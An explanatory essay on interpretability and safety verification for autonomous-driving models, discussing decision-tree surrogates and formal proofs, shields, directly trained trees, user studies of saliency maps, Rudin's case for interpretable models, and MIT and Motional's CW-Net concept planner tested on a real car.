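1. Divide the possible states into regions bounded by straight lines, one set for each leaf. Within a region the action is fixed, so simple linear formulas describe how the ball and the paddle move.
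2. State the claim that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps.
3. Have a solver search every possible starting state for a counterexample.

If there is no counterexample, meaning a starting position from which the paddle misses the ball, the tree never loses, because the same argument applies each time the ball returns to the top half. The search covers infinitely many states, which no number of test games could do. The tree had only 31 nodes, and the search took a few seconds and found a counterexample. Bastani and colleagues removed it by making the paddle slightly longer. An engineer who found a counterexample for a car would have to change the tree or restrict where the car may drive.

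The proof applies to the tree. Extending it to the original network requires a limit on how much the two can differ. Suppose a solver proves that a tree T always brakes at 4 m/s² or more when the gap is under 10 m. If the network N differs from it by at most 0.5 m/s² in every such state, then

$$T(s)\ge 4\quad\text{and}\quad|N(s)-T(s)|\le 0.5\quad\Rightarrow\quad N(s)\ge 3.5$$

The network therefore brakes at 3.5 m/s² or more. This argument requires its premise to hold in every such state, and fidelity figures can't establish that. An average squared error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 10 m/s² in one state out of 10,000.

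Finding a limit that holds for every state requires analysing the network itself, which the tree was meant to make unnecessary. Testing a grid of states works only if the network's output can't change much between grid points, and even then it is slow. For a car-following policy with five inputs, 100 values of each give ten billion combinations. At 10 milliseconds each, testing them all would take more than three years on one machine.

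Alternatively, the decision tree can control the car itself. In *Can you trust your autonomous car?* (2021), Schmidt and colleagues trained a network by reinforcement learning with safety distances built into the task, then extracted a decision tree with a method designed to preserve safety. They report that the tree was safer than the network, and prove that it avoids all catastrophic events under linearised dynamics, a simplified model of motion in which effects are proportional to their causes.

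That simplification limits how well the proof applies to real roads. For example, as a wheel turns further from its direction of travel, the sideways force on a real tyre reaches a maximum and the tyre then slides, but in a linear model the force keeps growing. A proof based on the linear model would therefore not cover a skid.

Because the tree was safer than the network, it must act differently in at least some dangerous states. It is therefore a misleading account of the network, since it leaves out the decisions that made the network less safe. An investigator studying a crash caused by the network should not rely on the tree to explain the crash.

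A network can also keep control of the car if another program blocks its dangerous actions. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a program, called a shield, in a highway simulator. The shield blocks any action that could bring the car within 20 m of another vehicle. Decision trees show which actions it blocks and when, for instance a lane change when another car is alongside. The safety guarantee covers the network because every action must pass through the shield. However, the trees explain only which actions were allowed, not why the network chose one of them.

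All these proofs depend on a model of the world. A ball in Pong follows known laws, but a cyclist may swerve without warning, so the engineer has to assume limits on how other road users move. If a lead car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the guarantee no longer applies.

A policy can also be easy to verify and still hard to read. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* verifies policies that combine the outputs of many trees. A solver can add up the outputs of a hundred trees, but a person working by hand can only follow a single small one.

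### Training a tree instead of extracting one

The network may be unnecessary if the tree itself will drive the car. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) argue that a tree extracted from a network is only an approximation, and that errors in it can lead to wrong conclusions about the car. They instead train the tree directly by reinforcement learning. Because the tree that people read is the policy, there is no need to measure its fidelity to a network.

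The difficulty is that reinforcement learning usually adjusts parameters by following gradients, and a yes-or-no split has no useful gradient. Moving a threshold from 20.0 to 20.1 m changes nothing for most states and flips the decision for a few. Earlier methods replaced each split with a gradual one:

$$y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(w\cdot x-b)}}$$

Here x is the list of state variables, w their weights, b the threshold and α the steepness. The output y, between 0 and 1, sets how much each branch contributes. After training, these methods made the gradual splits hard and kept only the variable with the largest weight in each split.

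Converting gradual splits to hard ones can change the policy. Suppose a gradual split gives a weight of 0.6 to a leaf that brakes at 4 m/s² and 0.4 to a leaf that does not brake. The car brakes at the weighted average, 2.4 m/s². After the conversion, the tree uses only the first leaf and the car brakes at 4 m/s². The tree that people read is again an imperfect copy of the trained policy.

Paleja and colleagues avoid this by using hard splits during training. Each split tests one variable and sends the state down one branch, while the training algorithm uses smooth approximations of these choices to calculate gradients. Each leaf contains a linear formula with a limited number of variables, similar to ORCAID's controllers. A tree with eight leaves needs only three comparisons and one short formula for any decision.

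They tested the method on six control tasks, four of which involved driving. In the driving tasks, the trees matched the alternatives or outperformed them by up to 33%, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the neural networks. They also demonstrated the method on 14 small physical cars. The driving tasks are far simpler than city driving, but the results show that a policy can be readable without driving worse. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) presents the same kind of tree for a wider range of robots.

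Training a tree directly is more attractive than extracting one from a network when a developer is designing a new policy with a short list of inputs, because it removes one source of error. But it can't explain a network that is already on the road, because a separately trained tree may make its driving decisions for quite different reasons.

### From camera images to objects

All the trees described here use named variables such as speeds, positions and angles. A tree could test pixels instead, but a rule like "if pixel 40,312 is darker than 0.3, brake" would mean nothing to a reader and would stop working if a cyclist in the image moved slightly to one side. Before extracting rules from a network that reads camera images, an engineer therefore needs a set of named objects and properties, such as "cyclist", "gap" and "closing speed".

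A simulator provides this vocabulary directly. Samadi and colleagues' student model received a list of exact vehicle positions and speeds from the simulation, while the original network received only images. They leave cases without such a list to future work. In a real car, the list has to come from a detector and a tracker, or from a concept layer, which is a part of a network trained to output named properties.

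Small measurement errors can change which rule applies. Suppose the car ahead is 20 m away and the gap is closing at 5 m/s. The time to collision is 4 seconds, which meets the condition in Rule 2. If the detector overestimates the gap by 1 m and the tracker estimates the closing speed at 4.8 m/s, the calculated time is 4.4 seconds, above the threshold of 4.23 seconds. Missing a cyclist causes a larger error because every condition about the cyclist is left out of the decision.

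The vocabulary also limits how well any tree can match the network. Suppose the list of objects omits brake lights, and among scenes with identical lists, the network brakes in the 70% where the brake lights ahead are on. A tree must assign the same action to all these scenes, so its fidelity on them can't exceed 70%, however large it grows. Adding brake lights to the list would solve the problem, but the engineer first has to suspect that they matter. Examining disagreements between the tree and the network can help, because scenes with the same list but different network actions suggest that the list omits something.

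## Whether explanations help people find faults and anticipate the car

An explanation is useful if people do a stated task better with it than without it. Even a faithful explanation doesn't help a safety driver who has two seconds to read it but needs ten. For driving models, the two most important tasks are finding faults in the model, for engineers, and predicting what the car will do next, for safety drivers.

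Trust and satisfaction do not measure how well people find faults or anticipate the car. Suppose a car stops for a cyclist in eight test scenes and fails to stop in two. If a display convinced drivers that the car always stops, they would trust it and predict correctly in 80% of the scenes, but they would miss both failures. If another display led them to expect trouble in four scenes, including the two failures, they would also be right 80% of the time, but they would be ready to brake when the car failed to stop. A study of drivers should therefore report how well they predict failures separately from their average accuracy.

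Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as a way to justify their decisions. A safety driver could likewise use an explanation display to justify leaving the car in control. Chaszczewicz also argues that even a perfect measure of faithfulness would not show that saliency maps are useful. People usually interpret the maps by eye, so someone has to test whether the conclusions they draw help with their task.

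### Finding a fault nobody suspects

Researchers often demonstrate fault-finding by planting a fault, such as a coloured dot beside every fire hydrant, and checking whether the attribution map highlights it. But an engineer with a new detector doesn't know what fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case. They added artificial cues to datasets, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and measured whether explanations revealed this reliance to a user who did not know the cue.

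One study tested feature attribution and two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how a network responds to a concept that a person has defined with examples, and the third kind ranks training examples by their influence on an output. None of the methods was effective when the user did not already know which cue to look for, and they did especially badly on cues that are not visible objects, such as a blurred background.

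A saliency map can only highlight places in an image, so it is hard to tell from one that a detector relies on a property such as blur. Suppose a developer recorded most cyclists from a moving car, and the detector learned to use the motion blur behind them. If a cyclist were in front of a hedge, a faithful map would highlight the hedge. An engineer might conclude that the detector relies on hedges, test it on streets without any, and find nothing wrong.

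Adebayo and colleagues also found that attributions can suggest that a model relies on a spurious cue when it does not. How much this matters depends on how many cues an engineer considers. Suppose a detector relies on 10 of 100 possible spurious cues, and the maps flag 70% of those 10 and 20% of the other 90. The engineer then gets 7 real faults and 18 false leads. These leads could still be worthwhile if checking each one means editing a few images and running the detector again. They would be a poor basis for retraining the detector without any check, or for telling a regulator that it has no other faults, since the maps missed three.

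*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown spurious cues after all, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Both works compare explanations from models that rely on a cue with explanations from models that don't. A difference between the two sets shows that the explanations contain evidence of the fault, but not that a person would notice it. An engineer usually has only one detector and no fault-free copy to compare it with.

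Neither work is about driving. There seem to be no controlled experiments in which engineers or safety drivers look for faults in driving models with and without attribution maps or extracted rules. Maps can help researchers who study them closely find faults, as when they led to the discovery that a lidar detector mistook a trailer for a car because of its number plate. But this example doesn't show how many faults the maps would miss, or whether the researchers could have found this one as quickly by looking at the detector's mistakes.

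A simple experiment could test whether saliency maps help engineers find faults. Researchers could train ten pedestrian detectors, deliberately making five of them rely on parked vans or road markings, and let engineers examine all ten for the same length of time. One group of engineers would get saliency maps, a second only the images and detections, and a third the output of an edge detector presented as a saliency map. The researchers would count the faults each group found and the sound detectors it wrongly rejected. The third group is needed because a convincing picture might encourage people to look harder even if it contains no information about the network.

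### Rudin's case for built-in explanations

If post-hoc explanations are unreliable guides to faults, a developer could instead build a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

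1. A post-hoc explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model.
2. A user who cannot tell where the two differ cannot rely on the explanation in any particular case.
3. In high-stakes decisions, acting on a wrong explanation can cause serious harm.
4. For many such decisions, an interpretable model can be about as accurate as a black box.
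5. Developers should therefore use the interpretable model and leave nothing to explain afterwards.

The first step applies better to surrogates than to attributions. A tree that imitates a planner will choose a different action from the planner in some scenes. But if deleting a cyclist from a scene lowers the braking by 3 m/s², that number is exact for that altered scene. It is incomplete rather than false, and the error comes from using it to answer a different question, such as how the car would respond to a cyclist on another street.

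Most of the disagreement about driving concerns the fourth step. Rudin's strongest examples use tables of meaningful variables, such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences. Driving policies with few inputs are similar, and directly trained trees have matched neural networks on simple driving tasks. But nobody can write a short list of rules for finding a pedestrian in 1.44 million pixels, so the argument is much weaker for perception. A planner that receives a list of objects falls between these cases.

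### A planner that chooses through named concepts

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested a partly built-in explanation on a real car. The work was a collaboration between MIT and the self-driving company Motional, and appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. The method, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), makes a planner choose its path using concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".

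The original planner receives a list of objects from the perception system, along with the map and the route. It works in three steps:

1. One network encodes the scene, and another proposes several candidate paths.
2. A third network combines the scene with each candidate and produces a list of numbers for that pair.
3. A final layer turns each list into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving, and the planner picks the path with the highest score.

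Kenny and colleagues trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving. To make CW-Net, they removed the final layer and put two new ones in its place. The first, a concept classifier, estimates how well each concept describes the scene and the candidate path. The second computes the path's score from those estimates alone. If h is the encoded scene, τ a candidate path and E the network that combines them, the score changes from

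$$r=R\bigl(E(h,\tau)\bigr)\qquad\text{to}\qquad r'=R'\bigl(C(E(h,\tau))\bigr)$$

where R is the old final layer, C the concept classifier and R′ the new scoring layer. The researchers trained C on labelled types of scene and R′ to prefer the same paths as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged. For the concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they used 130 million examples of driving scenes, each with several labels.

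Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because every score has to pass through the concepts. This is an advantage over an explanation that a language model writes after the decision. But the guarantee covers only the choice between candidate paths, not the network that proposes them. If that network proposed only paths that stop, the car would stop regardless of the concepts.

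The dashboard also showed the concept values for the chosen path only, and those values do not reveal why it beat the others. Suppose the scoring layer multiplies "approaching stopped vehicle" by −1 and "close to another vehicle" by −3, then adds the results:

| Candidate path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.8 | 0.7 | −2.9 |
| Slow down (chosen) | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.7 |

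In this made-up case, the stopped-vehicle concept has the same value for both paths, so it had no effect on the choice. But the driver would see 80% for the stopped vehicle and 30% for the nearby one, and would naturally blame the stopped vehicle. Showing the difference between the chosen path and the runner-up would answer the driver's question better.

The classifier's labels were also often wrong. On scenes held back from training, its average precision was 23% and its average recall 77%. For a concept with that precision and recall, the classifier would correctly detect the concept in 77 of every 100 scenes where it applied, and wrongly detect it in about 258 scenes where it did not.

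Even so, CW-Net drove almost exactly as well as the original planner, with every driving measure changing by less than 1% in closed-loop simulations on the nuPlan benchmark. This mildly supports Rudin's fourth step, but it is surprising given how inaccurate the labels were. One possible reason is that the concept values carry more information than their names suggest. For instance, a value labelled "close to another vehicle" could also rise near kerbs, and the scoring layer could learn to use that. The value would then affect the path, but a driver who read its name would misunderstand it.

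### Three surprising stops

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a Motional car and tested it on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, accompanied by a support engineer and a researcher. Tomov, who works at Motional and helped lead the study, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. The gaps made the car useful for the test because it sometimes behaved in ways that the driver misread.

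In the first case, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver manually moved the car farther from them, the value fell and the car started moving again. This supports the displayed explanation but doesn't prove it, because moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else. Moving the parked cars instead would have been a better test. This case also used a variant of the CW-Net architecture, so it is weaker evidence about the main design.

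The second case had a better control. The car braked beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. Just before each stop, the value for the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although no vehicle was there. When the team took the cone away, the car stopped in the same place, with nearly the same changes in speed and in the concept's value. So the cone was not the cause, but it remained unknown what made the planner respond as if to a stopped vehicle. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that the planner treats a scene like the stopped-vehicle scenes in its training data, but not why.

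### The cyclist and the emergency brake

In the third test, the driver approached a cyclist under manual control, then switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped safely every time, so the driver assumed, as most people would, that it had recognised the cyclist and planned the stop.

However, the display showed a probability below 1% for "close to cyclist" throughout these runs. When the driver noticed this, they began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The car had not failed once, so its behaviour had given no reason for more caution.

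Later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists, so the detection did not affect its plan and it chose paths that would have hit the cyclist. Each time, a separate rule-based safety system overruled the planner and stopped the car. MIT News describes this system as an emergency procedure that took over when the car got too close.

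A driver who had credited the planner with those stops might have relied on it in a situation where the emergency system reacted too late. The display gave the driver a reason to doubt the planner that watching the car could not, but it did not identify the cause. MIT News credits the explanations with revealing that the model was not configured to detect the cyclist, but Kenny and colleagues attribute that discovery to the later analysis. A low reading could also have come from a planner that accounted for the cyclist under another concept, or from an error in the classifier.

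Simpler methods might have revealed the same problem. A dashboard light showing which system had commanded the braking would have let the driver see that it was not the planner. An engineer could also have deleted the cyclist from the planner's input and found that the path hardly changed. Kenny and colleagues tried neither, so the case shows that a concept display can help but doesn't establish whether it helps more than these methods.

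The change in behaviour was also seen in only one driver, and no other driver repeated the runs with the display off. The driver knew that a researcher was there to study explanations, which may have made the percentages harder to ignore than on an ordinary shift.

### What the user studies measured

After the track tests, 120 people took part in an online experiment. They went through the three events from the driver's position. One group received the CW-Net explanation and the other a generic one, so that both had something to read. All participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken beliefs, such as that the cone had caused the stop.

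People's average agreement with the mistaken belief was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation (standard deviation 1.63) and 5.46 with the generic one (standard deviation 0.89). The difference is 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is very large for a psychological experiment. If the ratings in both groups followed a bell curve, a random person from the CW-Net group would agree with the belief less than a random person from the other group about 87% of the time.

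However, this task was easier than anticipating a car. Participants saw an explanation that pointed away from a belief and then rated that belief. The result shows that they understood and accepted the explanation, but they might have accepted a wrong one just as readily if it had been presented as confidently. In all three events the driver was mistaken and the display pointed in the right direction, so accepting it was always right. With a classifier that gives so many false detections, drivers would also meet cases where their first idea was correct and the display was misleading. An experiment with both kinds of case could show whether people learn when to believe the display.

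Further studies tested prediction more directly. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes one online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed data from 99 people after excluding those who failed attention checks. The larger study compared the concept display with information about speed and steering. Participants predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. MIT News also reports a significant improvement, but neither account gives its size. The figure of 1.58 comes from a different task and does not measure this improvement.

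A human, not the planner, drove the car in the road recordings used in the study of 99 people, so the study could not show what would happen when a driver's prediction led to a takeover that changed the scene. Nobody has shown that CW-Net prevents crashes. According to The Rundown, the researchers present it as a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of situations with one type of planner. They also report that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them.

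These experiments compared CW-Net with a generic explanation and with readings of speed and steering, but not with an attribution method. They therefore cannot show whether named concepts work better than, for example, a list of the road users with the highest removal scores. A direct comparison would show different groups of drivers the same events with concepts, removal scores or a light for the emergency brake, and ask each group what the car would do next. The difference between two informative displays would probably be much smaller than 1.58. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups requires about 64 people in each.

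### Objections to relying on built-in explanations

Rudin's advice is mainly for developers who have not yet chosen a model. Cars with conventional networks are already on the road, and after a crash an investigator has to examine the network that was controlling the car. Adding a concept layer requires access to the network's internals and a large set of labelled scenes, so an outside investigator without the manufacturer's help would still depend on model-agnostic methods.

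Built-in concepts may also omit the real cause. A developer chooses them in advance, and the planner's response to anything else has to pass through them. If a planner slows down because of a map error and no concept describes map errors, the display may show "approaching stopped vehicle" instead. The unexplained stop beside the traffic cone could have had such a cause. An attribution method over the planner's inputs doesn't depend on predefined concepts, so it could in principle point to the map. Each approach could therefore help check the other.

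Adding a concept layer also produces a different planner. Most of the network stays the same, but the layer that scores the paths is new, although MIT News describes the explanations as coming without any alteration to the original deep learning model. As with a student policy and its teacher, the two planners can have similar average scores and still choose different paths in a given scene.

If the original planner caused a crash, the concepts in the new version would therefore be only weak evidence about the original. If the new version was driving, its recorded concepts would be stronger evidence, because they belong to the planner that chose the path. But in the cyclist test, that record alone would not have explained why the car stopped, because a system outside the planner stopped it.
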